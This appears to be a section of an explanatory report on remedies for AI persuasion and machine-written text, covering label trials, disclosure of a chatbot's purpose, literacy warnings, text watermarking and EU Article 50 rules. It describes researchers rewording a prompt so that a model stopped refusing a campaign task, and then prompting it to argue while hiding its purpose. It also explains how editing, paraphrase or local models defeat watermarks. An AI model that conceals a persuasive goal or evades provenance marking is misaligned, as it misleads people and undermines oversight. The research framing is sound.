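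Campante and colleagues (2026) offer the explanation that readers compare sources. Suppose a good newspaper has an average error of 1 and the alternatives have an average error of 3, in invented units. AI fakes add 2 to the alternatives' error but only 1 to the newspaper's, because the newspaper checks its pictures. The newspaper's error has doubled, so readers are right to trust it less. But the gap between the newspaper and the alternatives has grown from 2 to 3, so readers have more reason to read it.

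The AI quiz lowered trust in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* only slightly, by about 0.02 points from the control group's average of 2.9 out of 3. Roughly 4% of subscribers in the control group cancelled, compared with 3% in the quiz group, so a fall of a third means about one subscriber in a hundred. The extra visits faded within about three weeks. In a separate survey of 1,683 people in February 2026, the researchers found no detectable effect on concern or trust.

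In the original survey, the AI quiz had no detectable effect on how much readers said they were willing to pay for news, but more of them kept paying. A newspaper relying on the survey alone would have concluded that warning readers about fakes only damages trust.

The experiment used images, and it is unclear whether a quiz about machine-written articles would have the same effect. Nearly all the participants already paid for a newspaper they trusted. In the researchers' model, an outlet no better than its rivals at keeping out fakes gains nothing from readers' growing concern. People who trust no newspaper may respond to the same warning by reading less news.

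## Tests of remedies

Since Floridi and Chiriatti proposed their remedies in 2020, researchers have run randomised trials of AI labels and of short warnings about chatbots, and the European Union has passed a law requiring machine-written text to be marked.

### Labels on written messages

For *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Isabel Gallegos and colleagues had GPT-4o write one message supporting each of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes, and corrected factual errors by hand. In July 2024, 1,601 Americans each read one message. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and the rest were told nothing about the author. The average shift in opinion with the AI label differed from the shift with no label by only 0.11 points, with a margin of error of about 1.8 points either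 way.

The label failed even though 92% of participants who saw a label believed it. It was also new information to many of them, since only 31% of participants who saw no label thought AI had written the message. But the label described the model as an expert, and a plainer one might have raised more doubt. Of five participant characteristics, only age seemed to matter. The messages moved older participants about 3 points less when they were attributed to AI than when they were attributed to a human expert.

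Other experiments have found that labels have some effect. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* describes one in which people judged arguments labelled as AI-written less persuasive than identical arguments labelled as human-written. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* reports that an "AI-written" label made health messages less persuasive, though strong arguments partly made up for it. The findings probably differ in part because the researchers measured different things. A reader can rate an argument as weak and still change their mind as much as other readers do. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) likewise reports that labels lower perceived accuracy but have limited broader effects.

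Labels work better on pictures than on text. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which labels lowered belief in an AI-made image's implied claim by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. A photograph is evidence that something happened, and that evidence disappears once people learn that software made the picture. But an argument for paying student athletes is equally good whoever wrote it. A label might matter more on a supposed eyewitness report, which, like a photograph, is offered as evidence that something happened.

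Labels can also mislead. The Debrief, a news site, describes research in which disclosing AI involvement made correct information less credible and misinformation more credible. Altay and Gilardi cite evidence from fact-checking that labelling only some false stories makes the unlabelled ones seem truer. If AI labels have the same effect, text from a covert operation that ignores the labelling rules would seem more credible because others follow them.

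### Telling people what a chatbot is for

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) compared an AI label with a fuller disclosure in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*. In July 2026, 1,500 UK adults each talked with GPT-5.6 about one of 60 policies. The researchers prompted the chatbot to supply facts, the strategy that had worked best in the earlier British trials, and chose policies on which those trials had produced fairly large shifts. They told all participants that the conversation came from a campaign promoting the policy.

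| What participants saw | Attitude shift (points) |
|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 |
| A prominent label saying that the chatbot was AI | 13.1 |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's purpose and instructions | 6.3 |

The fuller disclosure warned participants that the chatbot's goal was to change their opinion and named the position it would argue for. It also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the order not to reveal that goal. This disclosure cut the shift in opinion roughly in half, and the estimates showed a reduction for all 60 policies. The AI label made no meaningful difference, and the researchers could rule out an effect larger than 3.7 points.

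Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest that people learned nothing new from the label. At least 98% of participants in every group knew they had talked to an AI chatbot, and almost 30% of those who saw no label remembered seeing one. That explains the result for chatbots but not for written messages, where most readers without a label did not think AI was the author. A better explanation for both results is that people have little reason to doubt an argument because a machine wrote it, but they do have reason to doubt one with a hidden purpose, since someone who wants to win may have left out the other side's best points.

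The participants' answers fit this explanation. Those who saw the fuller disclosure reported looking for flaws and thinking of counterarguments more often, by about half a point on a seven-point scale. They also sent slightly more messages than the group that saw no disclosure, so they weren't cutting the conversation short. In a real campaign, though, some people would ignore the chatbot once they knew its purpose, and the experiment couldn't measure that.

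The disclosure combined several pieces of information, so the researchers can't tell which one mattered. Participants already knew that a campaign was behind the conversation, so they may have become wary because they learned that the chatbot was instructed to hide its aim. A campaign whose chatbot openly stated its aim might therefore lose less influence. People may also stop noticing such disclosures once they see them every day.

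Participants who saw the chatbot's instructions also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. This gives campaigns a reason not to disclose the instructions, just as people who use AI at work have a reason not to admit it. A legal duty to disclose would help only if someone checked the disclosures, because a dishonest campaign could describe its chatbot as neutral.

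### A four-sentence warning

A general warning doesn't need the persuader's cooperation. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested one that takes less than a minute to read. It explained that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasise one side of an issue.

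Two experiments, with 3,208 American participants in total, tested whether warnings reduce how far a chatbot shifts people's opinions. In the first, GPT-4.1 argued with people about housing policy, using either facts or emotional appeals. In the second, Grok 4.5 argued about one of 15 political questions, and some participants also learned which side it would take. On average, the warnings reduced the shift in opinion by 48%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Telling participants the chatbot's side did not clearly reduce the shift any further.

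"About half" is only a rough guide, because it averages percentages from topics on which people moved by very different amounts. The warnings reduced the shift by an average of 2.06 points, only about a quarter of the average shift of 8.42 points without a warning, although the two averages weight the topics differently.

Participants' trust in generative AI fell by 0.83 points on a 100-point scale, which could be due to chance. The small size of the drop is encouraging because general warnings about AI have made people doubt true news as well as false. But neither experiment tested whether the warning also weakens persuasion that benefits people, such as talking someone out of a conspiracy theory.

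Suppose 100 people each talk to a different chatbot that moves their belief by 10 points, and 90 of the chatbots argue for something true while the other 10 argue for something false. On average, people move 8 points towards the truth. A warning that halved every shift would reduce this to 4 points. If 90 of the chatbots argued for something false instead, the same warning would halve the average shift away from the truth. A better remedy would weaken only the misleading arguments. Requiring GPT-4o to be accurate largely did this in the experiments on conspiracy theories.

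Participants also read the warning just before the conversation, whereas the lessons Floridi and Chiriatti hoped for at home and at school would have to work months or years later. A company could instead display the warning inside its chatbot, but users might learn to ignore it.

### How a text watermark works

A watermark is a hidden pattern that lets someone with the right key test whether a particular company's model produced a text. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) describes a version of SynthID-Text, a method from Google DeepMind. When the model picks each word, a secret key and the preceding words replace the usual source of randomness.

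A simplified scheme of this kind, applied to the sentence "The ferry was late because of the", could work as follows:

1. The software draws two candidates for the next word in the usual way, for example "fog" and "weather".
2. It combines the secret key with the last few words of the text to give each candidate a score of 0 or 1. To anyone without the key, these scores look like coin tosses.
3. It writes the candidate that scored 1. If the scores are equal, it picks one of the two at random.

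The scores change with the preceding words, so the key does not favour "fog" in general. It also can't force a strange word into the text, because both candidates come from the model's own probabilities. Anthropic reports that users' ratings did not differ significantly when Google DeepMind tried its watermark on some of its Gemini chatbot's traffic.

To test a text, someone with the key calculates the score of every word. In unmarked text, about half the words score 1. When the two candidates differ, at least one of them scores 1 three times in four, so in watermarked text:

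expected share of words scoring 1 = 0.5 + 0.25*d*

Here *d* is the chance that the two candidates are different words. The table uses invented values of *d* and compares the expected number of words scoring 1 with the number in unmarked text:

| Watermarked text | *d* | Words scoring 1 | Words scoring 1 if unmarked | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion piece of 200 words | 0.8 | 140 | 100 | 5.7 |
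| Post of 20 words | 0.8 | 14 | 10 | 1.8 |
| Factual list of 200 words | 0.1 | 105 | 100 | 0.7 |

To keep false alarms at 1%, a detector can flag only differences of about 2.3 standard deviations or more. It would easily catch the opinion piece but would usually miss the short post, which has too few words, and the factual list, which leaves the model too little choice of words. Anthropic's example of this limited choice is a sentence about Isaac Newton's *Principia*, where the only correct next word is "Mathematica".

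### What defeats a watermark

Editing weakens the pattern out of proportion to the number of words changed. If each score depends on a word and the four before it, a score stays the same only when all five words do. An editor who changes a quarter of the words at random leaves about 0.75⁵, or 24%, of the scores intact. The opinion piece's difference then falls from 5.7 standard deviations to 1.3, which is too small to trigger the detector.

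Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports a similar drop in OpenAI's tests. The detector caught about 80% of 200-token passages, with a target of 1% false positives, but only 17% after someone changed a quarter of the words. A complete paraphrase removes the watermark, and a propagandist could have another model write the paraphrase.

Text length seriously limits marking on social media. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the EU's code on marking, puts the threshold for very short texts at 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words (quoted in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*). Most posts and comments are shorter than that.

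Watermarking also can't be enforced on models that people download and run themselves. As the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka points out, the software adds the mark while the model is running, without any retraining, so someone who controls the software can skip that step. A propagandist would lose little by using such a model, since even small ones can write persuasive messages.

Detecting Claude's watermark shows only that Claude probably worked on the text, perhaps by translating a person's essay. The absence of a mark doesn't show that a person wrote the text, and a key for Claude can't identify text from another company's model. Ordinary readers can't run the test. According to *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, Anthropic restricts the detector to selected organisations, such as regulators, news media, fact-checkers and some businesses. OpenAI is also limiting access at first,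 starting with researchers, and its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking as an early technology with "significant limitations".

### Who has to mark what

Companies were slow to adopt watermarks voluntarily. In August 2024, The Verge's *OpenAI won’t watermark ChatGPT text because its users could get caught* relayed a report that OpenAI had had a working system for about a year but was divided over releasing it. Some users had said they would use ChatGPT less if its text were watermarked. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Watermarking* (2025) says OpenAI also worried about tampering and about stigma for people who write in a second language. In November 2025, the institute found that Google marked its models' text but OpenAI did not.

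The EU's AI Act changed this. Article 50 sets out the following duties, all of which apply in December 2026:

| Duty | Who has it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Inform people that they are dealing with an AI system, such as a chatbot | The company providing the system | 2 August 2026 |
| Mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can read | The company providing the system | 2 August 2026 for new systems, 2 December 2026 for older ones |
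| Disclose deepfakes | Whoever uses AI to make them | 2 August 2026 |
| Disclose AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest | Whoever publishes it | 2 August 2026 |

The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) explains that the later date for older systems comes from the Digital Omnibus, a law amending the AI Act that took effect in July. That grace period has now ended. Jarovsky (2026) writes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that companies that fail to mark their output risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The law firm Cobalt notes that text in circulation before August does not need a mark.

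A voluntary code gives companies practical steps for complying. About 190 organisations have signed it, and the European Commission lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among them. Anthropic marks text from its current models worldwide because it doesn't yet have a durable way to limit the mark by region. In October, OpenAI said it would mark ChatGPT's text in the EU within weeks, and that businesses building on its models could choose whether to use the watermark.

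The duty to disclose public-interest text has a large exception. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, the duty lapses if a person has genuinely reviewed the text and someone takes legal responsibility for publishing it. A newspaper can therefore print an AI-written opinion piece without telling readers, provided that an editor has really checked it. This exception fits Floridi and Chiriatti's wish for clear responsibility better than their wish for visible boundaries, because readers know whom to hold responsible for an invented quotation even if they do not know that AI wrote the piece.

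China goes further than the EU and requires visible marks, according to CEPA, a think tank in Washington. No federal law in the United States requires watermarks on AI output. California requires large companies to mark images, video and audio, but not text.

Article 50 requires companies and publishers to disclose that AI was involved. Such disclosure had no measurable effect on persuasion in the trials by Gallegos's team and by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr. The article does not require disclosure of purpose, which halved the persuasive effect in the UK. A separate EU regulation comes closer by requiring political advertisements to be labelled as such and to name their sponsors, but it does not cover chatbots. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr recommend applying the same principle to chatbots.

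### Refusals and advertisements

AI companies can also limit persuasion by setting rules, such as OpenAI's 2020 ban on astroturfing, and by training models to refuse. OpenAI has tested how persuasive GPT-4o is. Its more recent models sometimes refuse to campaign, but the UK trial shows that such refusals can be fragile.

Before the trial, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr checked whether GPT-5.6 would argue for each position. In five of ten runs, it refused to support a flat tax "even if it results in higher taxes for lower-income individuals", and offered to compare tax systems instead. The researchers changed the wording to "even if some lower-income individuals may pay more tax", and the model complied in all ten runs. If it still refused half the time, the chance of this happening would be about one in a thousand. The model then argued for all 60 policies when instructed to hide its purpose.

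A change in business models is the remedy with the least evidence behind it. Floridi and Chiriatti called advertising mostly a waste of resources, but OpenAI now offers businesses tools to publish and measure advertisements in ChatGPT. An advertisement displayed beside an answer is easier to recognise than a recommendation within it. In the bookshop experiment, a "Sponsored" label did not significantly reduce the effect of a chatbot's promotion of particular books, so a rule that only requires such a label may not protect customers. A trial could compare the advice that chatbots funded by advertising and chatbots funded by subscriptions give people on the same questions.

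### Persuasion and volume

Warnings, disclosure of purpose and accuracy requirements can all weaken persuasion, but none of them reduces the amount of machine-written text. Watermarks might help with volume, though they don't make an argument less convincing. Someone who publishes hundreds of thousands of posts under invented names has no time to edit them, so the watermarks would usually survive. A search engine with access to the detectors could then rank those posts lower, but it would have to avoid penalising a plumber who used the same model to describe an honest business. The person publishing the posts could also switch to a model that doesn't watermark its text.

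A more direct way to deal with volume is to remove the reward, as the volunteers behind curl did when they stopped paying for bug reports. This works whichever model people use, but people who find real flaws also lose the reward.

Visible AI labels on written arguments seem to do little to limit either the volume of AI text or its persuasiveness. Publishers can label any number of articles, and readers find the arguments about as convincing as before. The case for labels therefore has to rest on readers' interest in knowing how a text was made, whether or not that knowledge changes their minds.
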